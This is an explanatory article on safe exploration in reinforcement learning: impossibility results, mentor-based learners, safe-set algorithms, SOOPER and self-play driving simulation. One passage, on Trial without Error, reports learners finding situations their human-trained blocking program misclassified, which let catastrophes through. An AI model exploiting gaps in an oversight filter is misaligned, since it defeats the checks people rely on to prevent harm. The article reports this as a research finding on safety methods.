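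The same argument applies to any finite number of swerves, so the car must swerve infinitely often. It must also take every other course of action that a program could specify infinitely often. If each swerve has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the car, its chance of surviving 1,000 swerves is at most about 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is less than 1 in 20,000. The chance of survival approaches zero as the swerves continue.

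The condition on the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, is that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. If one did, an agent that found it could stop experimenting, because no imaginary world could offer anything better. Cohen and colleagues add that all the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far would end the same way even without this assumption.

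One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, but he thought flying was unlikely and never tested it. It still bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on something enormous.

An agent that maximises expected reward on its own beliefs may sensibly stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a second action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% probability that the date never comes and a 25% probability that it has already come. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected score from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward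 drops to 1 in 103, and another try is no longer worth the loss. The agent may then miss a real improvement for ever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal, though Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable.

Developers do not build self-driving cars to become optimal in every computable environment. They rule out most imaginable worlds in advance, including any in which one more swerve would bring a huge reward, and they let software swerve at random only in simulation. The theorem also sets no date, so the destruction it predicts could come long after the car is scrapped. It therefore implies nothing about the crash rate of any real car. Cohen and colleagues mention self-driving car crashes as the kind of difficulty that might go away in practice as AI improves. They had in mind more advanced agents that cannot exclude any computable world in advance. For a car, the theorem mainly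 limits what a developer can ask for, because no software can learn by its own trials what is best in any possible world and also be guaranteed never to do serious harm.

### Letting someone else explore

Cohen and colleagues responded by designing a learner called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually takes the action that looks best on its current beliefs. Occasionally it hands over to the mentor and watches, more often when it expects to learn more about the world and the mentor's behavior. It starts with only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it asks for help eventually falls to zero. By then it performs at least as well as the mentor.

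In simulations, Mentee explored a grid of 100 squares that contained walls, rewards and traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every step for ever, while a reward square gave one point three times out of four. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. This is a very simple world, and the mentor's knowledge of the traps was perfect.

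Mentee's guarantee covers its long-run performance but not its safety. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still destroy itself while exploiting if it wrongly generalised from what it had seen. Mentee is also an idealised design that considers every computable environment, which no real computer can do. The tested version had to use a much smaller set of possibilities and an approximate planning method.

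Kosoy's method, delegative reinforcement learning, gives a stronger result for simpler worlds. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how an adviser behaves. It picks one at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If not, it lets the adviser act instead and learns from what happens.

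This works because Kosoy assumes that the adviser never takes an action that leads into a trap, so anything the adviser might do is safe. She also assumes that the adviser always has at least a small chance of taking the best action. Under these assumptions, the learner's average loss compared with the best possible policy goes to zero as it plans further ahead, even if the adviser is mediocre. If the learner plans sixteen times as far ahead, Kosoy's bound on the number of requests for advice only doubles, while her bound on the total loss goes up eightfold.

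These results are consistent with the example of the two environments with a and b swapped. In that example, the learner could find out which action was the trap only by taking one. If an adviser who avoids traps takes action a, the learner knows at once which environment it is in.

### Counting the chance of catastrophe in every round

A guarantee about average performance can hide a serious risk. If a car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal crash on each trip, its average trip looks almost perfect, but its chance of completing 10,000 trips without such a crash is only about 37%. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) accounts for this by measuring success over all rounds together. It defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, and the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding one in that round, given that none has happened so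 far. The learner's goal is to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

In each round, the learner sees its situation and either acts or asks the mentor, whose action it then observes. The learner never sees the payoffs, since in real life people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues wanted both regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

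The learner also needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. Suppose the mentor has shown the learner what to do in situation x′, and the learner does the same thing in situation x. The difference that this makes to its chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with doing what the mentor would do in x, is at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

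where L is a fixed number. Advice for one situation is therefore nearly as good in a very similar one.

Even with this assumption, their first theorem shows that if a learner asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. In that case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. The only general way to prevent this is to keep asking for help at a rate that never falls to zero.

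The proof divides the range of situations into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the learner can't work out which from what it knows about other sections. There are far more sections than questions, so in most sections the learner has to guess. A wrong guess is only slightly dangerous because the sections are narrow and local generalisation limits how bad the wrong action can be. But there are far more rounds than sections, so the small risks add up.

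Suppose a learner faces a million rounds and asks 1,000 questions. Situations are spread evenly along a line of length 1, which is divided into 10,000 sections, and L equals 1. The wrong action has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in the middle of a section, where it is most dangerous, and half that chance on average across the section. The learner asks no questions in at least 90% of the sections, and it is wrong in about half of those. Its chance of getting through all million rounds without a catastrophe is then less than 1 in 50,000.

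The positive theorem requires that the mentor's policy be learnable. The learner must know a family of policies that includes the mentor's, and the family must be simple enough for software to learn from examples in the ordinary setting where mistakes are not catastrophic. The family in the negative proof fails this test, because it allows any pattern of safe actions across the sections. (In technical terms, the family must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if situations arise with enough randomness. Both are standard measures of how many different patterns a family can fit.)

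If the policy is learnable and local generalisation holds, both the regret and the rate of asking go to zero. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and reduces the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. In each round, it picks a policy according to the weights and searches its records for a similar situation in which the mentor took the action that policy recommends. If it finds one, it takes the action, and otherwise it asks the mentor. The weights keep down the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the danger of each one. The learner's settings must be chosen in advance for the length of the run, and longer runs require closer matches.

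A learner could avoid catastrophe and still fail at its job. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to learners that also have to earn rewards in a world where each action affects what happens next. The learner's regret is how much less total reward it earns than the mentor when both start from the same place and act separately. If the mentor's first step leads to lasting success and the learner's leads into a trap, the learner's regret includes all the reward it misses afterwards.

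Plaut and colleagues proved, under similar assumptions, that the learner's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking for help both go to zero. The proof relies on the learner never seeing its payoffs. The learner therefore behaves the same whatever the payoffs are, so the guarantee against catastrophe holds for all allowed payoffs at once. This forces the learner into much the same situations as the mentor, with much the same probabilities, so its rewards can't be much lower than the mentor's. Unlike Kosoy's result, this one covers worlds with infinitely many situations, which matters for a car that never sees exactly the same street scene twice. However, it guarantees only that the learner will match the mentor, while Kosoy's learner can approach the best possible policy.

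Plaut and colleagues state that the 2025 algorithm is not ready for practical use. The rate of asking for help can fall extremely slowly when a situation has many features. Under their bound, a learner that describes each situation with one number must run sixteen times as long to halve that rate, and a learner that uses ten numbers must run about four million times as long. The bound describes the worst case, so a real learner might do much better, and they expect that starting with a set of recorded examples would help a great deal. A self-driving car would have such recordings, but it needs far more than ten numbers to describe a street.

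### When the mentor is wrong, slow or absent

The guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. If a mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, a learner that matches it perfectly has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one. Plaut and colleagues replied in 2024 that anyone who uses AI where the stakes are high should provide a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists. Kosoy's assumption is harder to meet, because her learner treats anything the adviser might do as safe, so a single dangerous habit of the adviser's could become part of the learner's policy. On the road, a self-driving car has already asked a person for guidance and received a wrong answer.

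Cohen and colleagues considered letting the mentor veto the learner's proposals. They thought this would be better if people could reliably spot dangerous actions, because it would interrupt the learner less, but they doubted that people always could. An experienced driver might never choose a strange and deadly series of manoeuvres, yet fail to see the danger when the software proposed it one step at a time.

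In all these models, the mentor acts in the same round in which the learner asks. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second, so if a person needs three seconds to understand the scene, the car will have gone about 40 metres before they answer. The proofs don't cover what the car must do in the meantime. Asking works best when the learner can wait safely. A surgeon's assistant can often do this, but a car on a motorway often can't.

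The learner must also recognise when to ask. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, which would normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, a learner that compared only the widths would wrongly treat the two as alike. Plaut and colleagues answer that a better description of the spots would place them far apart, and that the learner needs only a reliable measure of how unfamiliar a case is. They concede that their proof requires this measure to be perfect and that building a good one is a major open problem. The assumption of local generalisation is also hard to drop, because without it the guarantee can fail even when the mentor's policy is learnable.

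This error is most dangerous when the learner has high confidence. Suppose a car has watched its mentor drive over a thousand pale bags and then encounters a fallen person in a pale coat. If its measure of similarity gives too much weight to colour and height, the car will match the person to the bags and drive on without asking for help. If the measure instead understated similarity, the car would only ask too often.

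A mentor can pass on only what people already know, so a junior doctor whose seniors always prescribe the old drug learns nothing from them about a new one. If the new drug is better, Kosoy's guarantee doesn't apply, because the adviser never chooses it. Asking for help can protect patients from mistakes that experienced doctors know how to avoid, but it can't replace a trial of a new drug.

A car more often faces dangers that people already understand, but it may still have to act without a mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a learner could become more careful after bad but not catastrophic experiences, as a person does after serious food poisoning, although their model doesn't include this. Cohen and colleagues note that parents arrange a child's surroundings so that she can break an arm but not her neck, until she knows enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try.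 Other researchers start the learner with a policy they know is safe and let it move away from that policy only in small steps.

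## Algorithms that explore only where safety can be shown, and their test results

A learner can start with a policy that its designers know is safe and use the data it collects to show that some nearby actions are safe too. Its safe set consists of the situations and actions that it can show to be acceptably safe, given its data and assumptions. It expands this set repeatedly by trying the newly added actions and learning from the results.

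*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) sets two requirements for such a region. Every situation in it must respect the safety limit, and every action in it must lead to another situation in the region under any outcome the learner still considers possible. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall meets the first requirement because it hasn't hit anything, but it fails the second because no action can keep it safe.

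The designers have to give the learner some knowledge at the start. Without it, the impossibility results described above would apply, because the learner could not identify traps among its first actions.

### Going only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel's explorer checks for a way back before it goes anywhere. Under their definition, a policy is safe at level δ if a robot recalled at a random moment could return to its starting point with a probability of at least δ, according to its probabilistic model of the terrain. The user chooses δ.

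Several simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of forbidden actions is not enough, because the danger can depend on how often the robot repeats an action. Knowing that a way back exists is not enough either, because a robot in a valley may be certain that one of two paths leads home but not know which.

Planning with averages fails too. Suppose a gate on a robot's way home either always opens or never does, with equal probability. The robot has a 50% chance of never getting through, but a planner that averages the two cases treats the gate as one that opens on half of all tries, and so calculates that the robot will eventually get through if it keeps pushing.

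Moldovan and Abbeel proved that even deciding whether a sufficiently safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They therefore replaced the exact condition with a stricter one that a computer can check. For each place, the software first works out the best way home and a cautious estimate of the chance of getting back. It then looks for the policy that discovers the most while keeping the overall estimate at or above δ.

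The stricter condition makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be. In one test, a move had a 20% chance of leaving the robot without a way back, but the software treated that chance as 40%. The robot made the move only when the user accepted a safety level of 60% or lower.

They also simulated a rover on real height data from a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so craters were easy to enter but hard to leave. The figures below show how much each explorer reduced the uncertainty in its map over 15,000 steps.

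| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The explorer with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest of the others learned more than twice as much. A version that required a 98% chance of return but planned with average terrain, the mistake in the gate example, did as badly as the one with no requirement. No policy could guarantee a return. Caution also reduced learning, since the rover learned nearly five times as much at 70% as at 98%.

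### Certifying the next speed to try

A learner has to know something about actions it hasn't tried in order to extend a safe set. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, used a limit on how quickly safety can change between similar actions.

Suppose engineers want to find out how fast a driverless car can take a wet bend on a closed track. They measure how far the car slides sideways and set a limit of 50 cm. They know that each extra km/h adds at most 4 cm of slide. At 30 km/h the car slides 10 cm, which leaves 40 cm to spare, so every speed up to 30 + 40/4 = 40 km/h must be safe. The car tries 40 km/h next, and the engineers repeat the calculation.

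| Speed tried (km/h) | Slide (cm) | Room left (cm) | Highest speed now certified (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 20 | 30 | 47.5 |
| 47.5 | 35 | 15 | 51.25 |
| 51.25 | 44 | 6 | 52.75 |

The steps get shorter as the car approaches the limit, and it never tries a speed that could take it past that limit. This depends on the figure of 4 cm. If the engineers had wrongly assumed 2 cm, the algorithm would have certified 50 km/h as safe after the first run, and at that speed the car might slide as much as 90 cm.

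Real measurements also contain errors. Sui and colleagues handle these with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every speed. The margin is narrow near speeds the car has tried and wider further away. The learner certifies a speed as safe only if even the worst value within the margin is acceptable. From the certified speeds that could be the best or could extend the safe set, it tries the one with the widest margin.

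A speed that is safe in one bend may still leave the car unable to slow down for the next. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) addresses this kind of problem with a learner that enters a new situation only if it can get there and back through situations it has already shown to be safe. This combines a return path with the certification of nearby actions.

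Yang and colleagues prove that every method of this kind needs some assumption about smoothness. Once a learner has found the largest safe set that its current model allows, it can enlarge the set only by becoming more certain about what happens outside it. But all its data come from inside the set, so it needs a rule for inferring what happens outside. For example, if ice could begin anywhere on the track, a thousand safe laps of the dry part would not show that any other part was safe.

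### A budget for harm

Most current work describes the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. The learner receives a reward r for doing its job and, separately, a cost c for doing harm. It looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where sₜ and aₜ are the situation and the action at step t, E stands for the expected value, and d is the budget for harm. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps a little less weight. Since reward and cost have separate totals, no amount of reward can make up for exceeding the budget. Safe exploration adds a further demand, that every policy the learner uses during training must stay within the budget, as well as the final one.

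The budget limits only the expected cost, so it can permit a rare disaster. For example, a policy that does no harm in 99 runs out of 100 and causes a cost of 1,000 in the other has an expected cost of 10, which is within a budget of 15. Whoever sets the costs and the budget decides how much harm is acceptable.

In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that score task performance and safety violations separately. In one task, a small robot has to reach a target among vases and hazard zones. The simulator records a violation when the robot touches a vase, makes one move too fast or enters a hazard zone. Safety Gym gave researchers a shared way to count violations during training, and they still use its tasks to compare new methods.

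### SOOPER: exploring until the fallback has to take over

The older methods with safety proofs become very hard to compute in problems with many variables, while methods that can handle such problems often do harm during training. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm designed to combine the strengths of both.

SOOPER starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data and uses it as a fallback. It also trains several neural networks to predict what each action will do, and treats their predictions as uncertain where they differ.

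At each step, the exploring policy proposes an action. SOOPER then estimates the future cost of taking that action once and following the fallback policy from then on. It adds a penalty for every uncertain prediction along the way, which makes the estimate pessimistic. Finally it adds the cost of the run so far:

Φ = cost so far + γᵗ × pessimistic estimate of future cost

If Φ is below the budget d, the car takes the proposed action. If Φ reaches d, the fallback policy chooses the action instead.

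Suppose the budget is 15, and ignore the discount for simplicity. The run has cost 6 so far. SOOPER predicts a further cost of 4 if the car takes the proposed action and then drives cautiously under the fallback policy, and it adds a penalty of 3 for uncertainty. The total is 13, so the car goes ahead. Later, the run has cost 8, and the next proposed action has a predicted cost of 5 and a penalty of 3. The total is 16, so the fallback policy takes over. At each step, the rule checks that the car could still switch to cautious driving and finish within the budget. This lets the car enter places the fallback policy never would, as long as that policy could get it out again.

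SOOPER explores most boldly inside its learned model, where a crash harms nobody. It simulates many runs, ending each one when the fallback policy would have taken over in reality. The learner then receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback policy would have earned from there, which encourages it to find routes that earn more without triggering the fallback. It also gets a bonus for visiting places where the model's predictions are uncertain. The resulting policy drives the real car under the budget rule, the new data improve the model, and the penalties for uncertainty shrink.

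Wendl and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions and with a high probability that the user chooses, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every training run. They also proved that its regret, the total shortfall against the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of runs, so the average shortfall tends to zero. Several earlier methods had guarantees only for the final policy and could perform very badly during training.

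### What breaks when an assumption fails

The guarantee holds only if the fallback policy is safe in the real world. If tyres grip better in the simulator than on real roads, a policy trained there may brake too late, and SOOPER will switch to that policy when the car is in most danger.

These algorithms require an action's effects to change smoothly between similar situations, and the designers must know a bound on how sharply those effects can change. On a road that turns from wet to icy within a metre, observations from the wet part would make the car's predictions about the ice too confident.

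The uncertainty estimates must be calibrated, meaning that the truth lies within the learner's margins of error. This may be the hardest condition to check, because neural networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. If every network mistakes a fallen person for a bag, the penalty for uncertainty is close to zero, and the rule lets the car drive on.

The proof also assumes that disturbances follow a bell curve and that someone resets the system after each run. The bell-curve assumption seems to matter little, because SOOPER still stayed within its budget when Wendl and colleagues added a different kind of random error to the controls, as large as a quarter of their maximum setting. The resets are a more serious limitation, because a car on a public road doesn't get them.

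### Tests of SOOPER

For the main comparison, Wendl and colleagues used five simulated tasks, including a Safety Gym task, a walking humanoid and a race car. They trained each starting policy on slightly wrong physics, for example with a different motor strength, and let SOOPER continue learning on the correct physics. This imitates the simulation gap, though a gap that researchers design may be easier to overcome than one that nobody foresaw.

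The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR, an earlier method that also switches to a backup policy, and with two standard methods for constrained problems that do not guarantee safety during training. All the methods started from the same policy, and each experiment was run five times with different random seeds. SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five tasks, and its reward was as good as or better than that of any other method that also stayed within it.

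Other tests changed one part of the design at a time. When imagined runs did not end at the point where the fallback would take over, the learner kept incurring high costs, because nothing taught it to avoid the handover. In another test, the target was half the usual size. A fallback that only braked kept the robot within its budget, but the robot learned more slowly than with a trained fallback policy. Learners that had to learn their exploring policy from scratch failed to master the task within 200 runs.

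SOOPER was then tested on a real remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Each collision was scored by the car's kinetic energy, so a hard crash counted much more than a light touch, and the total score had to stay under a limit. Over five repetitions, the car came to earn about twice the reward of its starting policy while its measured collision score stayed within the limit. It also improved within the limit when its starting policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of a simulator.

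### Sampling-Based Safe RL: passing the test in every sampled world

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team at ETH Zurich, argues that penalties for uncertainty can make a learner too cautious. Its method samples several complete models of how the world might work. A policy may drive the real car only if it stays within the budget, less a small margin, in every model. If the car has poor grip in one model and hits a tyre there, the learner rejects the policy, however well it does in the others.

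SOOPER always rewards uncertainty, and researchers have to tune the size of the bonus. Vignola's team instead requires each run to gather a minimum amount of information. If the policy that looks best already gathers that much, the learner follows it. Learning stops when no safe policy could gather enough.

Their safety proof requires at least one of the sampled models to be close to the truth. For this, the number of samples M must satisfy

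M ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where δ is the accepted chance of failure, n is how many numbers describe the system's state, B limits how far the truth can be from the designers' first guess, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. Seven numbers describe the state of the race car. With invented values of 1 for B and φ, and 5% for δ, the formula requires about 109,000 samples.

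Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their small simulated tasks and 5 neural networks in the larger ones and on the real car. They describe the formula as a worst-case bound and found that far fewer samples were enough in practice. They also say that the theorems don't apply to the neural-network version. Even the main experiments with Gaussian processes used a faster sampling method that the proof doesn't cover.

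On two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the method still stayed within its budget in every training run, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both. In five larger simulated tasks, each run 25 times, the method stayed safe throughout and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SOOPER. The comparison with SOOPER used the same recorded data for both methods, but the developers of one method ran it, which is a weakness.

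Training on the real race car started from recorded driving and consisted of 75 runs with each of three random seeds. Averaged across the seeds, the reward rose above that of the starting policy and the car stayed within its safety budget of 15, which allowed it to touch the tyres lightly. The version that checked only the average had higher safety costs. The published curves show only averages across the seeds, so they don't establish that every run stayed below 15. Even if all 225 runs did, a car that exceeds the budget in one run out of 75 on average would still have about a 5% chance of the same result.

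### What "safe with high probability" means

A proof that a learner is safe with 95% probability assumes that the learner's model is correct. The remaining 5% covers only chance events within the model, such as misleading noise in the measurements. If engineers think there is a 10% chance that their smoothness limit is too low, the proof supports a safety probability of only 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, unless they have another reason to expect safety when the limit is wrong.

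In SOOPER and the sampling method, "safe" also means that the expected cost is within the budget. The full claim is therefore that, if the assumptions hold, the policy's average harm will be acceptable with high probability. But a passenger would probably want to know the chance of a serious crash on her own trip. Both papers leave limits on particular dangerous situations, rather than on total cost, to future work.

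The proofs are still useful because they show engineers which assumptions to check. If a learner causes harm more often than its proof allows, at least one of those few assumptions must have failed. Finding the cause of a crash is much harder when the learner has no such proof.

### Whether these learners are too timid

Yang and colleagues directly tested the criticism that a learner that goes only where it can prove safety will stay in a small region and never become good at its job. Their algorithm finds the largest safe region under its current model, collects data everywhere in it, rules out whatever no longer fits the data and the smoothness limit, and repeats until nothing changes. They then compared the resulting region with the largest region a learner with perfect knowledge could use.

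The algorithm never broke a safety limit. It found the whole safe region for a cart that moves along a line, 96% of it for a vehicle steering round an obstacle, and 52% for a pendulum. These tasks were small enough for a computer to check every combination of situation and action. They were also made easier because the algorithm started with a range of possible outcomes centred on the correct one.

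The results depended heavily on that initial knowledge. For the cart, the true smoothness constant was 1.73. With an estimate of 1.90, the algorithm still found the whole safe region, but with 2.00 it found only about 1% of it. The algorithm also started with perfect knowledge of a small area around the resting position, and without this knowledge it found 0.04% of the safe region.

On the wet bend, a slightly cautious estimate can stop progress completely. Suppose the car can change its speed only in steps of 5 km/h, and at 45 km/h it slides 30 cm and has 20 cm to spare. If the engineers assume that each extra km/h adds at most 4 cm of slide, they can just certify 50 km/h. If they assume 5 cm, they can certify only 49 km/h. The car can't be set to that speed, so the tests end at 45 km/h.

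Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high estimate of the smoothness constant and lowering it until the learner makes reasonable progress, but never below the true value. An engineer who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop. The researchers suggest estimating that value from recorded data, which helps only if the recordings include the places where things change fastest.

A learner that moves in small steps also can't reach a safe option if every route to it passes through unsafe ones. A bicycle is safe at a standstill with the rider's feet on the ground, and stable at 15 km/h, but it wobbles at walking pace, so a learner that has to certify each speed in turn may never reach 15 km/h. Vignola and colleagues therefore guarantee a nearly optimal policy only among those that the learner can reach through an unbroken series of safe ones. The same limit would apply in medicine,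 where a doctor can raise the dose of one drug in small steps but can't move from an old drug to a chemically different one that way.

There is also evidence that these algorithms are not always too timid. The race car doubled its reward without exceeding its budget, and the cautious Mars rover learned more than the reckless one. In a Safety Gym task, Wendl and colleagues started SOOPER from three policies with different degrees of caution, and it reached the best performance from all of them. These results suggest that timidity is mainly a problem when the learner starts with little reliable knowledge. Developers of self-driving cars start with a great deal, so timidity may be the smaller worry for them. A bigger worry is that the versions that work on real machines use far fewer samples than the theory requires, or penalties that researchers tuned by hand. These versions are less timid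 partly because they give up some of the protection that the proofs describe.

### Learning about danger from people

People can supply some of the missing knowledge, so the learner doesn't have to approach danger to get it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch a learner play Atari games for about four hours and block any action that would have caused a catastrophe. They then trained a second program to copy the person's decisions and take over the blocking.

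This method prevented all catastrophes when they were simple to recognise, without harming the learner's progress. In a game with more complicated catastrophes, it reduced their number but did not eliminate them, because the learner found situations that the blocking program misclassified. Learning software tends to find such gaps because it keeps trying whatever earns more reward. Saunders and colleagues also estimated that more complex environments would require an unmanageable amount of human labour.

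Blocking requires someone to see the danger in time. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) avoids this with a method called ReQueST, which DeepMind helped to develop. The software first learns a simulator from recorded behaviour. It then uses the simulator to generate scenes for people to score, including some whose scores it cannot predict confidently and some it predicts will score badly. It acts in the real environment only after learning from these scores. A car could learn this way that people object to driving over a shape that might be a person, without ever approaching such a shape.

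The first tests used simulated people in simple two-dimensional settings. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with human contractors and a three-dimensional task in which the software had to collect objects. The software behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as software trained by standard reinforcement learning. The contractors had recorded only safe behaviour for the simulator to learn from, so it had to extrapolate to show dangerous behaviour. A person can judge a simulated accident correctly only if the simulator shows what would really happen.

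## Driving experiments in simulation: training through crashes and probing other drivers

In a simulator, driving software can repeatedly pull out too late, and the only penalty is a lower score. What it learns is useful on the road only if simulated traffic behaves enough like real traffic, and human behavior is the hardest part to simulate.

### Learning against copies of itself

In self-play, software practises with copies of itself, a method that had already produced strong programs for board games and video games. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applied it to driving. Its simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users on one map, from lorries to pedestrians, and a single neural network controls them all. Each road user earns points for reaching its destination and loses points for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres.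 The weights on these points vary at random, so some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights and a few will drive against the traffic. For each road user, the network receives that user's weights but not the others', so it has to drive without being told how the others tend to behave.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give the penalty they used in a similar system, which they hope to deploy in the Estonian city of Tartu. A vehicle that hits another loses

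C × (1 + 0.1v)

points, where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how much this driver minds a collision. Reaching a waypoint on the route earns 0.25 points. At 50 km/h, a collision costs a driver with C = 1 about 2.4 points, or nearly ten waypoints. A driver with C = 0.1 loses only 0.24 points, less than one waypoint is worth, so it may accept a crash to get where it is going. The careful drivers learn from having to share the map with drivers like that. Late in training, 49% of collisions involved at least one vehicle with C below 0.1, although only about 19% of all pairs include one.

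The agents in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) also began by acting at random and crashing frequently. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tracked their progress on a test in which several motorway lanes merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions but mostly failed to merge across several lanes. After 100 billion steps, or about 90 million km, every vehicle got through. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, which would take one car 9,500 years. The simulator completed it in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

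The finished policy beat the previous best results on three independent simulated driving tests, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. The scenes in nuPlan and Waymax come from recordings of real traffic. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed all but five of them to problems with the test, such as scenes that began with the car already overlapping a pedestrian. They were judging their own software, though they published videos of the failures.

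They also ran a longer test, in which the policy drove an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents. For comparison, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. However, they had set every road user in this test to put safety first and had reduced the random errors in how vehicles moved, whereas human drivers share the road with people who are drunk, tired or reading a message. The result therefore shows that copies of the same policy rarely hit each other when they all drive carefully.

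Developers also use self-play. PlusAI, which makes software for self-driving lorries, explains in its post *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the most dangerous encounters are so rare that someone can drive for years without meeting a particular one. Waymo makes a similar case for its virtual worlds. Neither company's description of its training is evidence of how safely its vehicles drive.

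Gigaflow largely leaves out perception. Its vehicles receive the positions and speeds of nearby road users, with some random error, while a real car has to work these out from its sensors. Software trained this way never has to decide whether a pale shape is a person or a bag. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adding simulated camera images generated from recorded data. These images can come from a learned world model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what the car's cameras would show after each action. Such a network is likely to be least reliable for events that are rare in its recordings, such as crashes.

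### Learning on a real road

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), from the British company Wayve, describes a car that explored on a real road. The software started from random settings, and its only task was to follow its lane using one camera. Its score was the distance the car travelled before the safety driver took control. It learned the task in a handful of attempts.

The safety driver's intervention ended each attempt, much as a crash does in a simulator, so the software could learn from a mistake before it hurt anyone. This works only if the driver notices every mistake in time. She may have a second or two to react if the car drifts out of its lane, but she may not have that long if it pulls out in front of a lorry.

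Learning harder skills on real roads would also take too long. A fleet of 1,000 test cars driving day and night would need nine and a half years to match one Gigaflow run. Even mastering the merge took Gigaflow's vehicles 90 million km, far more than safety drivers could reasonably supervise, especially while the software was still bad at merging.

### The simulation gap at a pedestrian crossing

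Sisask and colleagues trained their software on a detailed map of Tartu and tested it at simulated pedestrian crossings. The car stopped in 39% of the 64 scenes in which a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb. When they repeated the scenes with the pedestrian already walking, the car stopped in 14%, passed behind her in 71% and drove across in front of her in 15%.

Much of this comes from the training. Simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths at a steady pace, and the software earned no reward for stopping to let them cross. Passing close behind them was therefore safe. A real pedestrian may stop or turn back, and a car passing that close can hit her. More training with the same simulated pedestrians wouldn't correct the mistake, because they never stop or turn back.

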